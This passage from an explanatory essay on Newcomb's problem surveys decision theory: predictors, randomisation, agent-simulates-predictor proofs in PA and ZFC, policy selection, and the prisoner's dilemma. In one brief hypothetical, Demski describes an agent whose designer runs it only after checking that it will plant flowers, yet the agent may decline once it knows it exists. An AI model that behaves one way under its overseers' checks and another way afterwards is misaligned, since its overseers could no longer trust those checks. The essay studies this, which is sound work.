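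Fearful thinks that the predictor's skill fixes the probability of each prediction given your choice, and that you control only how likely you are to make each choice. Realist thinks that you choose independently of a prediction the predictor has already made. This gives two formulas for the probability of each combination of choice and prediction:

- Fearful: P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction given choice)
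- Realist: P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction)

Let q be the probability that you take one box, and p the probability that the predictor expects you to. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, the two sets of probabilities are:

| Your choice | Prediction | Fearful | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 0.9q | qp |
| One box | Both boxes | 0.1q | q(1 − p) |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.1(1 − q) | (1 − q)p |
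| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.9(1 − q) | (1 − q)(1 − p) |

Fearful's expected payoff is 900,000q + 101,000(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Realist's is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0, whatever p is. Both players maximise expected value, so Wolpert and Benford see no conflict between that principle and dominance. They consider the question "not properly posed" until someone says which game it is about.

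They also prove that you cannot play both games at once. If the predictor's accuracy is above one half for both choices, your choice can be independent of the prediction only if you are certain to make one of the choices. For example, suppose the accuracy is 0.9 and you take one box a quarter of the time. Then you take one box 75% of the time when the predictor expects one box, but only about 4% of the time when it expects both. In Realist, these two figures must be equal. Since the same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring.

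Neal objects that Realist's game drops the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. If the prediction is independent of your choice, the predictor is only guessing. Neal adds that two-boxers don't need this independence. They can accept all of Fearful's probabilities and still evaluate both acts, as Lewis prescribed, using the overall probability that the million is there. That probability is 0.3 in the example, so taking one box is worth $300,000 and taking both is worth $301,000.

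If Neal is right, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree on every number in Fearful's column and still disagree about whether to imagine the prediction changing with the choice, a question that the probabilities of choices and predictions can't settle.

Wolpert and Benford note that their mathematics would be the same if the "prediction" came after your choice, or even if the predictor watched you choose. They think this makes the two players' assumptions easier to compare, because Realist would then have to believe that you can hide your choice completely. But Yudkowsky points out that if the predictor is known to watch you choose before it fills the box, every decision theorist would take one box. Causal decision theorists treat this case differently from the original problem, so an analysis that treats them alike has left out the causal order their argument depends on.

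Nick Bostrom's "meta-Newcomb problem", which Yudkowsky describes, makes the order uncertain. About half the time the predictor fills the box before you choose, and otherwise it does so afterwards. A second, perfectly reliable predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after you choose, or you will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. An EDT agent takes one box. But a CDT agent that expects to take both should conclude that its choice will affect the contents, and so take one. If it expects to take one, it should conclude that the contents are already settled, and so take both.

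### A problem that nobody can finish describing

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) go further in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* and argue that the usual statement doesn't describe a problem at all. You face Newcomb's problem only if you believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take. They argue that "how many boxes you will take" has to mean how many you will take in circumstances where you believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes you will take. This explanation contains the phrase it is meant to explain, so the regress never ends. You could stop it by reading the phrase as simply "two boxes", but then two-boxing would be trivially correct. They conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it, and they find a similar regress in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

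They reject the reply that the prediction is about "those circumstances", meaning the ones you are in. The short program described earlier, which calls the agent once for the prediction and once for the act, gives some reason to think they reject it too quickly. The program and the agent's code are both finite, and the code can refer to the program by name, so the agent can prove what follows from each choice without writing out an infinite description of its situation.

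### A predictor that reads the policy

A complete description has to specify what the prediction depends on. It could depend on the act you will perform, on your policy (including any probabilities with which you choose), or on the way you think. A predictor that reads your policy and one that foresees your act make the same forecast if you always do the same thing, but their forecasts can differ if you randomise.

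Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a program against a predictor that reads its policy. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent that has no basis for assigning probabilities to some of its hypotheses chooses the policy with the best worst case. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability q, and the predictor's accuracy is R for an agent that always makes the same choice, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability:

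- q(2R − 1) + (1 − R)

A perfect predictor therefore expects one-boxing with the same probability q, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected payoff is ten times the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, plus (1 − q) for the extra dollar. This payoff rises with q if 10(2R − 1) is greater than 1, which means R is above 0.55. Below 0.55 the best policy is always to take both boxes, and at exactly 0.55 every policy does equally well. Lewis's formula for EDT gives the same threshold for these prizes.

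The agents chose the best policy at every accuracy tested and earned the highest available average payoff over 1,000 games. But Aryal and colleagues gave them the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment only tests whether the program calculates correctly. It doesn't show that an agent would learn from experience to take one box.

Aryal and colleagues say that a CDT agent would do worse here because it would take both boxes. That is true of a CDT agent that chooses an act and treats the prediction as fixed. But in the program, the agent picks a policy and passes it to the environment, which uses it to make the prediction. The choice of policy therefore causes the prediction, and CDT applied to that choice would recommend the same policy.

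The difference between choosing acts and choosing policies also matters for learning. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and others that, in problems like this, agents that learn the value of each act can settle only on "ratifiable" policies. Roughly, these are policies whose acts still look best to an agent already following them. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable here, because an agent with that policy could depart from it once and earn an extra dollar without changing the prediction.

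### A predictor that detects your decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes Newcomb's problem as a set of structural equations, in which the quantities on the right cause the quantity on the left. With the usual prizes, they are:

```
theory     = f1
beliefs    = f2
prediction = f3
act        = f4(background, theory, beliefs, chance)
money      = 1,000 × act + 1,000,000 × (1 − prediction)
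```

The prediction and the act each equal 1 for taking both boxes and 0 for taking one, and each equation has its own random term. "Background" covers everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. The equation for the prediction leaves out the act, which comes later, but it includes the player's decision theory, since that might affect things the predictor can measure, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity.

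Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure this. The paper's measure is how much people would earn on average if a policymaker could make everyone follow a given theory, for example through education. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" prediction would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. The average advantage of EDT is then:

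- 1,000,000Δ − 1,000

CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. Suppose a predictor has been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, but uses only their backgrounds. Teaching everyone EDT would not change any of its predictions, so Δ is zero and everyone would lose $1,000. If the predictor has the same record because it detects which theory people follow, Δ could be large, and teaching everyone EDT could make them much richer. The policymaker therefore can't work out which theory to teach from the record alone.

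A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. Sjölander's measure concerns which theory to give people before the predictor examines them, and causal decision theorists agree that this choice of theory can affect the prediction. Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", under which agents should maximise their own payoff instead of the average effect of an act across the population. This theory also recommends taking both boxes.

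### Players who toss a coin

If a player lets a fair coin decide how many boxes to take, a predictor that can't predict the coin can't expect to be right more than half the time. The statement that the predictor is nearly always right therefore doesn't specify what it will do in this case, and the problem needs a further rule that does.

Nozick's rule is that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise. The perfect policy-reading predictor and Hoang's predictor instead fill the box with the probability that you will take only that box. Hoang also mentions a predictor that fills the box whenever this probability is at least one half. The best policy is not the same under all three rules:

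| Rule for filling the box | Average winnings from tossing a fair coin | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty for anyone who randomises | $500 | Always take one box |
| Fill it with your probability of taking one box | $500,500 | Always take one box |
| Fill it if that probability is at least one half | $1,000,500 | Toss the coin |

Sjölander gives a general condition for cases where the probability of an empty box depends smoothly on your probability of taking both boxes. If the slope of that relationship is always above 0.001, you should always take one box, and if it is always below 0.001, you should always take both. Otherwise it may be best to randomise. For example, suppose the predictor runs two copies of you and leaves the box empty only if both copies take both boxes. The probability of an empty box is then the square of your probability of taking both, and you do best by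 taking both 0.05% of the time, which earns an average of $1,000,000.25.

### Transparent boxes and impossible predictions

If both boxes are transparent, you can see what the predictor has done before you choose, and can make your choice depend on it. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that you will actually take only that box. There are four policies you could have:

| Your policy | Which prediction would be correct? |
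|---|---|
| Always take one box | Only "one box" |
| Always take both boxes | Only "both boxes" |
| Take one if the second box is full, both if it is empty | Either |
| Take both if the second box is full, one if it is empty | Neither |

Under the third policy, whatever the predictor expects comes true, so its accuracy doesn't determine whether you find the million. Under the fourth policy, you always do the opposite of what it predicted. More computing power wouldn't help, since there is no correct prediction for it to find. (With an opaque box, you could do this only if you had some other way of finding out the prediction.)

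Drescher's version avoids both difficulties, because the predictor only has to predict what the player would do on seeing the million. Each of the four policies determines that choice. The predictor fills the second box for a player who always takes one box and for a player who takes one only when the second box is full. It leaves the box empty for a player who always takes both and for a player who takes one only when the second box is empty. This last player sees the empty box and takes only that, but this doesn't make the prediction wrong, because the prediction was about what the player would do if the box were full.

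### Which problems are fair

Two-boxers often say that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky describes how they compare it to a superintelligence that gives a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green. Believing this might be profitable, but that would not make it reasonable.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on a class of problems he calls "decision-determined", in which the payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. The reward for believing in a green sky falls outside this class because it depends on a belief. Newcomb's problem falls inside it. Someone might take one box because of a calculation, a superstition or a liking for the number one, and in each case an accurate predictor will have put the million in that box.

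An unfair predictor might reward only people who list their options in English and choose the last one in alphabetical order. "One box" comes after "both boxes", so these people take one box and find a million dollars in it. Everyone who takes one box for any other reason finds it empty. No sensible theory of choice could do well here, so doing badly in this case is hardly an objection to a theory.

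It is harder to say whether a more realistic predictor is fair. Sjölander has to assume that if two theories recommend the same act to everyone, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing from followers of either. Otherwise, followers of one theory might be harder to read. A predictor that relies on body language could easily violate this assumption, since a person who takes one box after a long struggle may look much like a two-boxer. Nozick's rule raises a similar difficulty, because someone who takes one box after tossing a coin to decide gets nothing, while someone who takes one box deliberately gets a million. This is fair only if the decision to toss the coin counts as part of what the player decides.

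Hoang gives an example in which payoffs depend on how sure you are of your own choice. There are ten boxes, and you may take one. A predictor that knows everything you know puts a prize in the first box that you think you have at most a 10% chance of choosing. There must be such a box, and you can work out which one it is, but you also think it at least 90% likely that you will choose a different one. Hoang uses this to prove that no way of making decisions can guarantee the choice that looks best by the agent's own conditional expectations. The proof does not apply to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, because AIXI's definition prevents the environment from responding to the agent's uncertainty about its own decisions. Hoang considers this unrealistic, because any real agent is part of a world in which others can study it.

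Causal decision theorists could also define fairness more narrowly, so that a problem is fair only if the payoffs depend on what your act causes. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and two-boxers could blame the predictor for their losses. We can't choose between the two definitions by appealing to fairness, because each allows only the kinds of dependence that its supporters already think a rational agent should consider.

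## Does the prediction depend on an agent who can work it out?

When both boxes are transparent, a player can see what the predictor expected. A player with enough computing power could find this out with the box closed by working through the predictor's reasoning. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which this ability costs the player almost a million dollars. Decision theorists call it "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev published a formal model of it in May 2011.

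### A predictor with less computing power

Suppose the predictor has time for a thousand steps of computation and the agent has time for a million. The predictor can't run the agent's code to the end, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has. The agent follows UDT and has the predictor's code. Drescher's argument then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's code and finds out what it predicted.
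2. The agent now gives that prediction a probability of 1. This probability stays at 1 whether the agent supposes that it takes one box or both.
3. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee all this without running the agent, because steps 1 to 3 end in two-boxing whatever it predicts. It expects two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

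The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation was accurate, and so was the prediction. The agent would have done better with a different decision theory, as long as the predictor could tell that this theory would lead the agent to take one box.

The predictor never simulates the agent, so the two programs don't get stuck simulating each other forever. The predictor needs only the general fact that the agent takes both boxes once the agent knows the prediction. An agent this powerful could make any prediction wrong by doing the opposite, but it has no reason to, because that would earn it nothing extra.

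UDT fails here, although it recommends taking one box even when you can see the million. The usual versions are updateless only about what they observe. They do update on what they calculate, so once the agent has derived the prediction, it treats the prediction as a fixed mathematical fact.

### Peano arithmetic and set theory

In the formal model, one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. The stronger axioms are ZFC, the standard form of set theory, which is enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC proves everything about whole numbers that PA proves, and it also proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't prove this about itself, and it can't prove that ZFC is even consistent.

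Both of the cases below use the same fact. Take a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that it finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1:

- If PA proves that the program returns 1, it does return 1, because PA is sound.
- If the program returns 1, PA can prove this by writing out every step of the run.

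The written-out proof is finite, though it may contain far more than N symbols because it has to record the contents of the program's memory at each step.

The agent follows the same procedure in both cases. It looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, and then $0. It acts on the first proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it never finds one. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

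Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, while the predictor can search PA for as long as it needs.

1. The agent finds no proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would prove this and leave the opaque box empty. The agent would get $1,000, so ZFC would have proved something false.
2. It finds no proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, because it would act on that proof and get at most $1,000,000.
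3. It finds no proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000,000, for the same reason as in step 1.
4. It does find a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If it takes one box, PA proves that it does, so the predictor finds that proof and fills the box.
5. The agent takes one box. The predictor eventually reaches the PA proof that writes out the agent's run, and fills the box.

This agent gets $1,000,000. It can't run the predictor in the time it has, but it can prove that the predictor will be right.

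Now swap the two systems, so that the predictor searches ZFC up to a fixed length and the agent searches all proofs in PA. There are infinitely many of these, so the agent needs a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can tell whether an endless search would ever succeed. The predictor can then prove the following in ZFC:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA can prove this by writing out the predictor's run, so PA also proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent therefore acts on a proof of $1,001,000. Since PA is sound, the agent really gets that amount, which it can do only by taking both boxes.
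2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA can prove this too, and so proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. The agent therefore acts on a proof of $1,000 or more, and really gets what that proof promises. With the opaque box empty, it can do this only by taking both boxes.
3. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This proof is short, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

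This agent gets $1,000.

| | Agent uses ZFC, predictor uses PA | Agent uses PA, predictor uses ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms | Agent | Predictor |
| More computing power | Predictor | Agent |
| Prediction | One box | Both boxes |
| Choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Winnings | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One agent ends up with a thousand times as much as the other because the two can prove different things. The ZFC agent can prove that the prediction will match its choice but can't derive the prediction itself. The PA agent can derive the prediction but can't prove that it will match. The predictor's accuracy can't explain the difference, since the prediction is right both times.

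The result doesn't depend on the limits on proof length. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes a version without them, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. One side has a halting oracle for ZFC. The other has a more powerful oracle for PA extended with every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where a finite calculation can check P for any given number. The side with ZFC still has stronger axioms, and the other side still has more deductive power. The agent again takes one box if it has ZFC, and both boxes if the predictor does.

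### Whether the second agent makes a mistake

The agent that reasons in PA may be right to take both boxes. It can't prove that ZFC is consistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including false statements about what agents will do. As far as this agent can prove, the predictor's forecast could be worthless. We know the predictor is reliable, but the agent has to choose without that knowledge.

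Taylor's version limits this objection but doesn't remove it. If ZFC is consistent, that version adds its consistency to PA, because consistency is a claim about all possible ZFC proofs, namely that none of them ends in a contradiction. The agent therefore has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom and still takes both boxes. But a consistent system can prove false statements, so the agent can't prove that ZFC is right about what it will do.

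Giving the agent more trust in the predictor wouldn't be enough. If the agent could derive the prediction and prove it correct, it could prove which choice it would make before making it. It could then prove anything about the choice it wasn't going to make, which is how spurious proofs arise.

The commenter who raised the consistency objection still found something worrying in the agent's reasoning. PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" but doesn't prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000." In logic, both statements are true because the agent never takes one box. The agent can prove the first because the predictor has already foreseen that it will take both boxes.

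### A rock or a reasoner

Slepnev included "agent simulates predictor" in a list of open problems in decision theory. Nesov replied that the predictor in this problem is basically a rock. A rock's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the agent should take both boxes. On this view, the agent does badly only because the problem was set up with a rock that predicts two-boxing instead of one that predicts one-boxing.

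Slepnev objected that a human could win in this situation and UDT couldn't. Nesov thought this compared two unrelated problems, since the human meets a predictor that expects one-boxing and the UDT agent meets one that expects two-boxing. A difference in winnings proves nothing about the agents if they face different problems. Another participant accepted that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but said we shouldn't adopt that sense just because UDT uses it. Nesov answered that the arguments for UDT's sense might be strong enough to settle this case too.

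Dai returned to the exchange 13 years later and argued that the predictor, unlike a rock, bases its prediction on how the agent's algorithm works. The predictor reasons that the agent uses a version of UDT that updates on logical facts, and has so much computing power that it will inevitably simulate the predictor. After the agent does this, two-boxing will look better to it whatever the prediction was, so the predictor expects it to two-box.

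You can test the two descriptions by changing the agent. Suppose its algorithm now takes one box whatever it learns about the prediction, and the predictor can tell. A two-boxing rock would still leave the opaque box empty, but Dai's predictor would fill it. So the prediction depends on the agent's rule for using what it has derived. Nesov is right about the narrower claim that once the agent has derived the prediction and is comparing the two acts, the result won't change the prediction.

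As in Drescher's problem with transparent boxes, CDT evaluates the act and FDT evaluates the policy, which here is the agent's rule. But an agent that wants to choose its rule needs a way to do so before the prediction it derives affects the choice.

Nesov now prefers a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and may ignore the result if it does. Whether the agent learns the prediction then depends on its own behavior, which the predictor may also be able to foresee. An agent that predictably doesn't simulate the predictor could find the million.

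### Claiming nine dollars out of ten

A stronger player can also lose out in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human.

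The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1 because a dollar is better than nothing. Slepnev called this the "stupid winner paradox", since two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each.

Dai sees the same reasoning here as in Newcomb's problem. The weaker player can't simulate the stronger one, but knows that the stronger player will work out the weaker player's number and give the best response to it. So the weaker player can choose the number whose best response suits them.

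The weaker player doesn't have to be certain that the stronger player will foresee a high claim. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a smaller game with a limit of $3, in which each player claims either $1 or $2. Let p be the probability that the stronger player foresees a claim of $2 and settles for $1. Claiming $2 pays 2p dollars on average, and claiming $1 always pays $1, so claiming $2 is better if p is above 0.5. Similarly, if a claim of $5 would certainly succeed in the $10 game, claiming $9 is better when the probability that the stronger player gives way is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

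Commenters pointed out that this is closer to the game of Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If you know the other won't swerve, you should, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is always better. One commenter noted that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent. Another replied that a rock can't win, because it doesn't want anything. A third said that the weaker player would get the same result by showing their number and leaving the room before the other player wrote anything, so the advantage comes from being the first to commit.

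The stronger player could instead adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees. If the human understood this, their best response would be to write 5 as well, and both would get $5. But if the human wrote 9 regardless, the stronger player would get nothing instead of $1. So it matters whether the opponent's number depends on the agent's policy. Always taking one box in Newcomb's problem carries a similar risk, because the agent forgoes $1,000 if the predictor really is like a two-boxing rock.

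### Choosing a policy early

Slepnev said that the existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent first think briefly and decide how it will use whatever it works out later.

The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market, in which traders bet on whether statements are true. The agent follows three steps:

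1. Run the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and use its rough probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an act.
2. Continue running the inductor until stage n.
3. Give the results to the policy and do what it returns.

If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, an agent that will run its inductor to stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 20.

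The predictor can also run an inductor, but only to some stage before n. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to work out which policy it chose. When the agent chooses, it doesn't know the prediction, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. It does best to choose a policy of taking one box and keep to it after working out the prediction.

The agent's best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box only when it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. It then gets the million every time and the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent should always take one box.

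Logical inductors also remove much of the difference between stronger axioms and more computing power. An inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems, so this kind of agent could come to trust a predictor that uses ZFC without proving that ZFC is sound.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right time. Its probabilities may be nonsense if it chooses too early, and it already knows the prediction if it chooses too late. The mathematics describes behavior as n goes to infinity, but it doesn't specify when a particular agent should choose.

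In one of Demski's examples, there may be no suitable time to choose a policy. A designer wants an agent to plant flowers, and runs it only after checking that it will. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before working out that it exists, it will choose to plant flowers. But if its axioms or sense data tell it from the start that it exists, it may see no reason to plant any.

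Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems of this kind at the very beginning and deciding what to do as soon as you find one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. According to Martín Soto, extra stages protect better against learning something too soon, but they give more control to a very early stage that may make silly decisions. Soto argues that the timing problem can't be solved in general, because you would have to know in advance exactly which information you wanted to use.

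### Ignoring what you have derived

The agent could also work out the prediction but not use it when deciding how many boxes to take. In a discussion of Slepnev's model, one commenter suggested that the agent might prove that relying on any proof above a certain length would earn it only $1,000, and so choose a shorter proof that led to the million. The reply was that only using the long proof does harm. The agent could find it and ignore it, but the versions of UDT at the time had no rule for doing this.

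An agent will find it harder to ignore the result of its simulation if it needs that result for something else. Suppose the agent also wins a small prize for correctly reporting what the predictor expected. It then has to use its simulation for the report but not for the choice of boxes. The designer of one algorithm for such problems suggested dividing the output into parts and choosing each part separately. The agent would need a way to decide how to divide its output, and might also have to prove that it would report its own simulation correctly. The designer also suggested giving the simulation to a separate subroutine that would be easier to reason about.

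An agent might also learn from experience to limit its own calculations. Suppose it plays many times against a predictor that can simulate it only when it runs short programs, and otherwise predicts two-boxing. The agent can learn that it gets the million whenever it keeps its programs short and takes one box. This doesn't help an agent that plays only once, or one that cares so little about later rounds that it takes the extra $1,000 straight away. Such an agent could practise on smaller imaginary problems before choosing, but it would have to learn this early enough for the predictor to foresee its choice.

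### Being updateless about logical facts

Dai says the obvious lesson is that agents should be updateless about logical facts as well as observations, choosing a policy as if they hadn't yet derived the prediction. But Dai adds that nobody knows how to do this without causing other problems.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why logical facts are harder to deal with than observations. In the simple models where UDT works, the agent knows all of mathematics at the start. It can choose an act for every possible observation, and later it only has to look up the answer. But an agent that is still learning mathematics can't prepare a response to every result it might derive. It has to choose a complicated program to run later, and that program will be more capable than the agent itself. This resembles a person's problem of getting a more powerful AI to carry out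 their wishes.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent could be fully updateless about logic, rather than partly updateless in the way that policy selection allows. It considers a problem in which the predictor uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin toss. The predictor might ask you for money because the digit is even, and explain that it would have given you a larger sum if the digit had been odd and you were the kind of person who pays when it is even. Paying can be a good policy if you choose before working out the digit, but once you know that the digit is even, paying only costs you money.

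Under Demski's method, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to work out before it chooses its policy. To pay when the digit is easier, it has to choose earlier, when its beliefs are less reliable. Demski thinks this trade-off is real, because an agent that ignores an easy calculation has to take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises two further concerns. An updateless agent may be stuck with a mistaken starting belief that later evidence can't correct. It may also find it harder to coordinate with others, because it settles on a policy before learning what they will do. In the $10 game, two agents that committed early to writing 9 would get nothing.

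## Does another player's choice depend on yours?

The other player in a prisoner's dilemma is usually just a person trying to solve the same problem, who may or may not think as you do. Lewis argued that this can be enough to give each player a Newcomb problem, even without a predictor that has a brain scanner or your source code.

### Each prisoner as the other's predictor

Lewis starts with Newcomb's problem and removes the details that don't affect the decision. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, as long as you can't influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided your million depends on a process that could have been used to predict your choice. Running a replica of you is such a process, and the easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner's choice is therefore a rough simulation of the other's,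 and the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner".

A stranger may be a poor replica of you, but with Lewis's prizes a poor replica is enough. He requires only that the other player match your choice with a probability above 0.5005, averaged over the case where you cooperate and the case where you defect.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that the players would have to be highly confident that they were replicas of each other. They then couldn't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and he thinks a game without those outcomes is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Badici replies in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) that Lewis never required such confidence. If you think there is a 51% chance that the other player will match you, all four outcomes are real possibilities, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. Céspedes also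 sides with Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

Bermúdez also argues that a prisoner's dilemma has two players with preferences, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem only reacts to one player. Neal considers this a dispute about terminology, which doesn't help either prisoner decide.

J. Howard Sobel pointed out, and Badici accepts, that you can be almost certain the other player will match you without your choice being any evidence about theirs. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will cooperate and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that they will. The probability that you match is then about 98%. But the probability of a match is 0.99 if you cooperate and only 0.01 if you defect. The average of the two is 0.5, which is below Lewis's threshold, so EDT recommends defecting. Under EDT, expecting the other player to match you is a reason to cooperate only if their cooperation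 would surprise you given that you defected.

### An exact twin

In the clearest case, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT, an agent and its psychological twin play a game with Lewis's payoffs. Both know that they reason the same way, and they choose in separate rooms without communicating.

EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. FDT chooses an output for the decision function wherever it is computed, so it treats the twins' choices as one. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if that output is cooperation and $1,000 if it is defection, so FDT also recommends cooperating.

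For a CDT agent, defection still dominates, so two CDT twins get $1,000 each. Lewis accepts this result and would defect even if he were certain that the other player would choose as he did.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, objects that when a CDT agent imagines cooperating while its twin defects, it is imagining something that could not happen. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem over whether to imagine the prediction changing with your choice.

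The twin case does rule out one explanation two-boxers give for missing the million, though. In Newcomb's problem, they can say that the predictor set it aside for irrational people. In the twin case, nobody set it aside, and each twin misses out only because the other followed CDT. That doesn't prove that either twin made a mistake, since each did as well as possible given the other's choice.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

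The writer and AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter made a case for cooperation that requires only that the other players be rational, not that any of them be an exact twin. His June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), describes a game he ran by post with twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting anyone, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

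His argument goes as follows:

1. If reasoning determines an answer to this problem, every rational player will reach that answer.
2. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect.
3. Each player prefers $57 to $19.
4. So the rational answer is to cooperate.

Hofstadter denies that this involves any mysterious influence. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Suppose you have written 49 for the same problem, and the other answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. Correcting your mistake changes what you believe is in the envelopes without changing the answers inside.

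He adds that besides reasoning well, each player must rely on the others to be rational and to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. He calls such players "superrational".

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 4. A causal decision theorist can accept that all rational players will give the same answer and hold that this answer is to defect. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't help the argument, because children don't get 39 by asking which answer would be best for everyone to write down. Step 4 follows only if a player may treat the shared answer as still open and settle it by comparing what each possible answer would bring about. FDT recommends reasoning this way, and CDT rejects it.

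Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. A cooperator who had defected would have got $39. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then treated that number as fixed and defected. Some of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

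Players who reason alike don't always have to act alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each send a telegram, and the sender wins a billion dollars if there is exactly one. If all twenty send one, or none does, nobody wins. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number came up. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then about 38%, so each player has nearly a 2% chance of winning. Someone whose number doesn't come up will be tempted to send a telegram anyway, but if they all did, all twenty would send one.

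### Two embezzlers

Most people who face a prisoner's dilemma are neither twins nor perfect reasoners. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, are about to flee to different countries. Company rules stop them from paying themselves, so each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the last morning, a new rule allows employees to pay themselves up to $1,000. Each can now cancel the other's $1 million payment and take $1,000 for herself.

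The payoffs are the same as Lewis's. Neal assumes that the two women care only about their own money, that neither can ever retaliate, and that neither knows much about how the other makes decisions.

Let p be Alice's estimate of the probability that Sue cooperates, while Alice is still undecided. Suppose it would rise to p + δ if Alice cooperated and fall to p − δ if she defected. Under EDT, the advantage of cooperating is:

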